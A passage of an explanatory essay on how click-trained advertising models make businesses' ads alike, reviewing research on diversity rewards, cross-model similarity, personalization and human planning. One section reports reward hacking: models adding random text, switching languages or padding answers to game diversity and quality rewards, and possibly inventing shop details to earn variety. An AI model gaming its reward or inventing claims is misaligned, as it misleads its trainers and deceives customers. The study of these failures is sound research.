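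*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) applies a similar reward to rewriting, which is closer to what AdLlama does. The reward counts diversity only among rewrites that pass a check that they still do the original task, so a nonsensical rewrite gets no reward for being unusual.

In both papers, the set contains answers to a single prompt. If it instead contained texts from different businesses, the contribution would reward variety between users, but this too is a derivation without a published test. Contributions shrink as the set grows. A single story among 99 questions contributes only 0.012, so the platform would have to rescale the reward or compare each text with a small sample. Contributions also change as other businesses copy a framing, so the platform would have to keep updating them.

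### How a model can exploit a diversity reward

Any diversity reward depends on a measure of difference, and a model can learn to exploit flaws in that measure. In a Darling experiment that rewarded differences in wording on mathematics problems, the model learned to switch languages or comment on how hard the problem was. It was slightly less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model that answered a mathematics problem correctly and then added random text, which made its answers look different. The researchers tried weighting diversity by how closely the response resembled the prompt, but the model then added text superficially related to the problem. It didn't do this when a reward model scored the whole response. A click reward model also scores the whole text, so it might prevent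 the crudest tricks.

A reward for new wording wouldn't stop a model from repeating an old idea in different words. For example, "Looking for your next great read?" and "Which novel will keep you up tonight?" may get equally many clicks, and the reward would count them as different. Measures of meaning are better but also have flaws. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards stories for differing in genre, tone, style and the names they contain. A model could exploit the reward for different names by using unusually many or few, so the researchers tested a penalty that keeps the number of names close to the original model's.

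MODA's quality gate is similarly limited by its reward model. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, so one version learned to open its answers with needless phrases such as "As a model...". Removing those openings raised that version's quality score by 20 percent.

A more serious risk in advertising is that a diversity reward can encourage false claims. The easiest way to make one bookshop's advertisement unlike another's is to include a specific detail, such as "family-run since 1897". If the owner hasn't supplied any details, the model can earn the reward by inventing some, and customers may click on the advertisement. A platform would need to check each claim against what it knows about the shop before rewarding the advertisement for being different.

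### Who would pay for the variety

A population-level objective would disadvantage some shops more than others. With λ at 1, four shops in ten get a question with a click score of 0.5, while one in ten gets a deadline with a score of 0.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a question would have had a 57 percent chance of getting more clicks than that deadline. The penalty applies only in training, so the shop with the deadline isn't compensated for making everyone else's advertisements more distinctive.

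The shop might still benefit if people tire of a common framing. In the crowding example, the platform does best when a quarter of advertisements use framing A, but every business using B would then prefer A. If businesses took turns using A a quarter of the time each, they would all average 3.125 percent, more than the 3 percent they get when everyone chooses freely. The platform could also charge less to advertisers whose texts add variety.

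If people don't tire of similar advertisements, variety brings no extra clicks for advertisers to share. The platform might still want variety to make the feed more pleasant, but advertisers would lose clicks as a result, probably without knowing. A shop owner who asks for help with an advertisement is likely to assume that the tool is suggesting the best text it can for that shop.

Owners can also add variety themselves, though this takes some work. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* found that changing participants' incentives made their texts more varied, and that much of the added variety came from their own edits rather than from more work with the AI. Participants with more AI experience tended to stay closer to the AI's suggestions, so owners may edit less as they get used to the tool.

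## Can variety between users be restored without changing the objective?

A platform could keep its training reward and change how people use the model. It could offer a choice of models, give one model information about each user, or ask users to do a different part of the writing. In experiments with general-purpose models, variety between users rose most when a person planned the text or made the last revision. Switching models and personalizing them seem to help less.

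### Choosing a different model

Letting each bookshop pick its favorite of ten models would make the shops' advertisements more varied only if the models wrote differently from one another. Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, tested this by giving models and people the same creativity tests. An earlier version, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), covers 22 models and 102 people. Its three tests asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, a chain of associated words, and ten unrelated words. The answers are all lists, so shared habits of sentence structure couldn't make the models look alike.

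The models did at least as well as people on individual originality, but their answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. The statistical tests used only one model from each of seven families, so the similarity can't come from comparing models made by the same company. Telling the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but people's answers still varied more.

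In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used a simpler test that avoids the problems with embeddings. Parikh asked 105 models to name one thing in each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a car brand, and to pick any word. Each model answered each request eight times, and Parikh counted identical words. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the responses.

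For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American students surveyed around 2004:

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer, on average | 69% | 36% |
| "Oak" as a tree | 95% | 31% |
| "Orange" as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Effective number of answers, with one vote each (14 categories) | 2.2 | 8.9 |

The last row is the most relevant to a choice of models because it counts only each model's favorite answer. When each model and each person had one vote, the top answer got 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the people's. In a category with those shares, two randomly chosen models would both give the top answer 56 percent of the time, and two randomly chosen people would do so 12 percent of the time.

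Avoiding the most common answer doesn't help much either. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, they chose mustard 91 percent of the time. When Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit, 44 percent of the answers were durian and 34 percent were rambutan. A hundred plumbers who each asked for an unusual advertisement might likewise get only a few kinds. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports a similar problem with longer answers. Some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but models from different companies still tended to propose digital and technological solutions.

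Parikh's requests contain almost no information, while an advertiser's request at least names a product. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used 100 requests based on real users' questions to chatbots. One request, for a short description of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, was close to advertising. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and their descriptions shared two other phrases. Two sellers of phone cases could therefore use models from different companies and still publish the same opening.

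### What survives the re-evaluation

Across all 100 requests, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Schaeffer and colleagues found a baseline of about 0.7 for answers expressing different ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues also checked the study's best-known example, in which 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The version of the paper they quote says the answers form "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Another version claims only that two regions stand out on a flattened chart. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained answers to the same request from 43 of the original study's models and had a language model label the comparison in each answer. About 90 percent compared time to a river and 3 percent to weaving, and the rest used many rarer comparisons.

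So the two-cluster description was wrong, but correcting it makes the leading idea look even more dominant. Time was also an unusually favorable example, since answers about it were among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models. People might converge on the river metaphor too, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers for comparison but excluded them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

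Another measurement in the study suggests that the choice of model still matters somewhat. For each request, Jiang, Chai and colleagues pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and picked out the 50 most similar, which came from about eight models on average. They would all have come from one model if each model's answers resembled only one another. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the answers would have come from about 22 models if the choice of model made no difference, but caution that nobody knows what the number would be for 25 truly diverse writers.

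The evidence that models share favorite answers therefore still holds, though *Artificial Hivemind* alone can't show that they converge more than people do. Wenger and Kenett's tests and Parikh's counts included people, whose answers varied more than the models' did. But those answers were short lists and single words, which are very different from advertisements. Aoki and colleagues found more varied wording in advertisements from five models than in those from one, so switching models may vary a bookshop's wording more than its pitch.

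Rewording the request is easier than switching models but has a similar limit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the embeddings more varied, but the increase was clearer within each model than between models, and the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

It is unclear whether newer models will be more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that diversity across models fell over three years of releases. Parikh found that answers became more conventional in four of six major model families, though some recent Claude models gave less conventional answers. Parikh found no clear overall trend after separating small models from large ones.

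### Would models trained on different platforms differ more?

Neither Parikh's list of 105 models nor the list of 22 in Wenger and Kenett's earlier version includes a model trained on clicks or sales, so their findings can't show how much AdLlama differs from a model trained on another platform's results.

Models optimized separately by different platforms might differ more from one another than general assistants do. Platforms may have users with different tastes, such as for questions or discounts, and may reward different outcomes, such as clicks or purchases. Chance in training could also lead models to use different framings that work equally well. But the models might differ less if the same kinds of text get clicks everywhere, or if several platforms start from the same general-purpose model.

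Parikh's results show that later training can separate models with a common origin. Two DeepSeek models descended from the same base model had different favorite answers in 40 of the 96 categories, and the newer one was among the least conventional models in the census. But when Parikh tested three series of open models at successive stages of training, imitation training moved them furthest toward the common answers, and the later preference and reward training changed little. None of these stages was click training, which could have a larger or smaller effect.

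Even if the platforms' models differed widely, people on Facebook might not see more variety. If Facebook's model favors questions and another platform's favors jokes, someone scrolling through Facebook would still see mostly questions. A bookshop could stand out by writing its Facebook advertisement with the other platform's tool, but the joke would suit a different audience and might get fewer clicks.

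Facebook could instead train several models itself, but models trained on the same clicks would probably rank framings in much the same way.

### Personalizing one model

People's answers vary partly because their circumstances do. Countries were one of only two categories in which the models' answers were less concentrated than the students'. Two thirds of these American students named the United States, while the models almost never did. Students from 50 countries would probably have named many more countries, and a model that knew where each user lived could give similarly varied answers.

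*Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl, 2025) tested personalization on a task close to advertising. The researchers asked 331 people to write a marketing campaign for a fictional company that sells lab-grown meat. They randomly assigned each person a generic, partly personalized or fully personalized assistant. The fully personalized assistant had a summary of the person's psychological and creative traits and a summary of an interview about their marketing experience and working style. The researchers also generated 100 campaigns without human participants.

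They call their measure of variety "creativity", but it is based on how different a campaign is from the average campaign:

| Who wrote the campaign | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 31.8 | 26.8 to 36.7 |
| Person with generic assistant | 53.7 | 48.2 to 59.2 |
| Person with partly personalized assistant | 56.5 | 51.0 to 62.1 |
| Person with fully personalized assistant | 52.3 | 46.8 to 57.8 |

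The three groups of people do not differ reliably. Full personalization scored 1.4 points lower than the generic assistant. If the groups' errors are independent, the confidence interval for that difference runs from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The gap of about 22 points between AI alone and a person with the generic assistant is far too large to be due to chance.

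Kelley and colleagues nevertheless argue that personalization counters homogenization. Among the top third of campaigns by quality, full personalization raised the variety score by 20.5 points and partial personalization by 15.5, and both increases are statistically significant. But full personalization also improved quality, so it affected which campaigns reached the top third. The people behind those campaigns may therefore have differed between the groups in other ways, despite random assignment. The overall averages hardly differ, so full personalization probably made the remaining campaigns less distinctive.

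The experiment may still underestimate what personalization could do for a platform, because everyone was promoting the same company and the personalization used information about the writer rather than the business. An advertising tool would have different facts for each shop. One bookshop might hold a crime-fiction evening every Thursday while another buys back used textbooks, and a model given these facts could write advertisements that no other shop could use. The experiment better represents several copywriters working on one bookshop's account.

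Personalization can also take effort. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMail*, studied eight people writing delicate emails with AI tools. One said they spent 20 minutes thinking about the nuances before writing. Others typed a single label such as "polite" and found it didn't convey what they meant. The researchers then built a tool that lets people save an approach and reuse it. In a test with 16 people, the tool cut the setup time for later emails by 58.5 percent.

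A platform could avoid some of this work by learning from the edits users already make. One participant always replaced the tools' opening, "I hope this message finds you well", with their own greeting, and wished a tool would remember it. If Meta's tool recorded that a plumber always deletes exclamation marks, it could leave them out of the plumber's next advertisement. This would preserve the plumber's style but wouldn't give the plumber new ideas.

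### Changing who does what

In Kelley and colleagues' experiment, involving a person made far more difference than personalizing the assistant. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* examines which part of the work that person should do. Each story went through a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did every step for some stories, and GPT-4 Turbo did every step for others. For the rest, people did only one kind of work and the model did everything else.

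The researchers collected 427 drafts and revisions, written with the help of 333 people. They measured diversity as 1 minus a story's average similarity to others written from the same prompt with the same division of labor. Stories by people alone averaged 0.53 and stories by AI alone 0.19. The mixed arrangements fell in between:

| What people did | Diversity of the final story | Change since the first draft |
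|---|---|---|
| Planned | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Wrote the draft | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 | Small increase |
| Revised | 0.40 | +0.23 |

Planning and revising gave the most variety, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Reviewers added almost none, because they could only comment on the story and the model often didn't follow their suggestions.

Later AI steps reduced the variety that people had introduced but didn't erase it. When people planned, the first drafts were about 0.21 more diverse than those by AI alone. By a rough calculation, three quarters of that lead remained after two rounds of AI revision. When people wrote the draft from an AI plan, a little less than half of the lead remained. The final stories were still significantly more diverse than those by AI alone, so the researchers' statement that AI revision "largely erased" the variety from human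 drafts is too strong.

Plans may last longer because the model mostly reworded and elaborated what it received, while people more often removed or transformed parts of the plot. Rewording preserves any unusual event already in the plan. Without a human plan, the model can use the same event in separate stories. Two AI-only chains that started from the same prompt both produced a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

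The comparison between planning and revising isn't quite even, because a person contributed twice when revising but only once when planning. Human revision may also have lowered quality. On a scale from 1 to 7, other people rated the creativity of the final stories at 4.54 when people revised and 5.33 when people reviewed. Neither that difference nor any difference between a mixed arrangement and AI alone was statistically significant, but with about 24 stories in each group, the study could have missed a moderate loss.

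The model's settings probably made the AI stories more alike. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5 and the same random seed throughout. When they raised the temperature to 1 and changed the seed each time, the AI stories became more varied, but remained less varied than stories by people alone.

A bookshop owner who does the planning might choose to advertise the story of a customer who found her late father's handwriting in a used atlas, and let the tool write the sentences. AdLlama's users did something between planning and drafting, since the text they typed already contained the pitch. An owner whose advertisements were fully automated would at most approve what the model had planned and written. This is closest to reviewing, although the owner can reject an advertisement and the reviewers in the experiment couldn't.

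A click-trained model might also preserve less of a plan than GPT-4 Turbo did. Suppose the owner asks for the atlas story, but the reward model scores questions higher. Click training could then push the model to write "Looking for your next great read?" and leave out the atlas. Rewarding the model for following the plan would help, but that would change the objective.

### When users accept the defaults

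The three proposals need different things from users, and each fails in its own way when users do nothing:

| Proposal | What users must do | What the platform must do | If users accept the defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of models | Pick a model | Maintain several models that really differ | No gain, unless the platform assigns models itself |
| Personalization | Supply details, or allow the use of existing records | Collect, store and use information about each business | Could work for businesses with distinctive records |
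| Human planning | Supply an idea | Ask for the idea before generating text | Fails if the tool fills in the plan |

Letting bookshops choose from several models would probably add little variety by itself, because many would keep the default. The platform could assign models at random, which takes no effort from users, but this would add less variety the more alike the models are. Random assignment might also give some shops a weaker model than the one they would have chosen.

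Settings that users rarely see can also affect variety. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn off reasoning before an answer, and 22 gave more conventional answers with their default settings than with reasoning off. A platform could look for such settings and change them for everyone, though it would have to check whether this made the advertisements worse.

Personalization is the easiest to automate, since a platform already has a business's page and past advertisements. It would help least when a business is new or its records resemble its competitors'. Users also can't easily tell whether it is working. In Kelley and colleagues' experiment, 72 percent of the people with the generic assistant thought it was tailored to their preferences, compared with about 90 percent of those with personalized ones. A plumber could therefore believe a suggestion was written for their business when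 other plumbers were getting similar ones.

Human planning has the best evidence of increasing variety, but it depends most on users' effort. Even paid participants didn't always do the work themselves, although the researchers told them not to use AI, blocked pasting and recorded their typing. The researchers dropped 40 of 467 stories because of admitted AI use, text that appeared without typing, a suspicious dragon story that several people submitted, or an earlier step with one of these problems. A busy shop owner under no such rules could ask ChatGPT for the plan, and the idea would then come from another shared model.

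A platform could make planning easier by using its records to ask a specific question. The bookshop's owner might see "Would you like to mention your Thursday crime-fiction evening?" instead of an empty box labeled "Describe your business", and have to answer yes or no before the tool writes anything. Answering would take only a few seconds, and another bookshop would get a different question. The platform could test this by giving half of its bookshops a specific question and the other half the empty box, then comparing the advertisements each group publishes.
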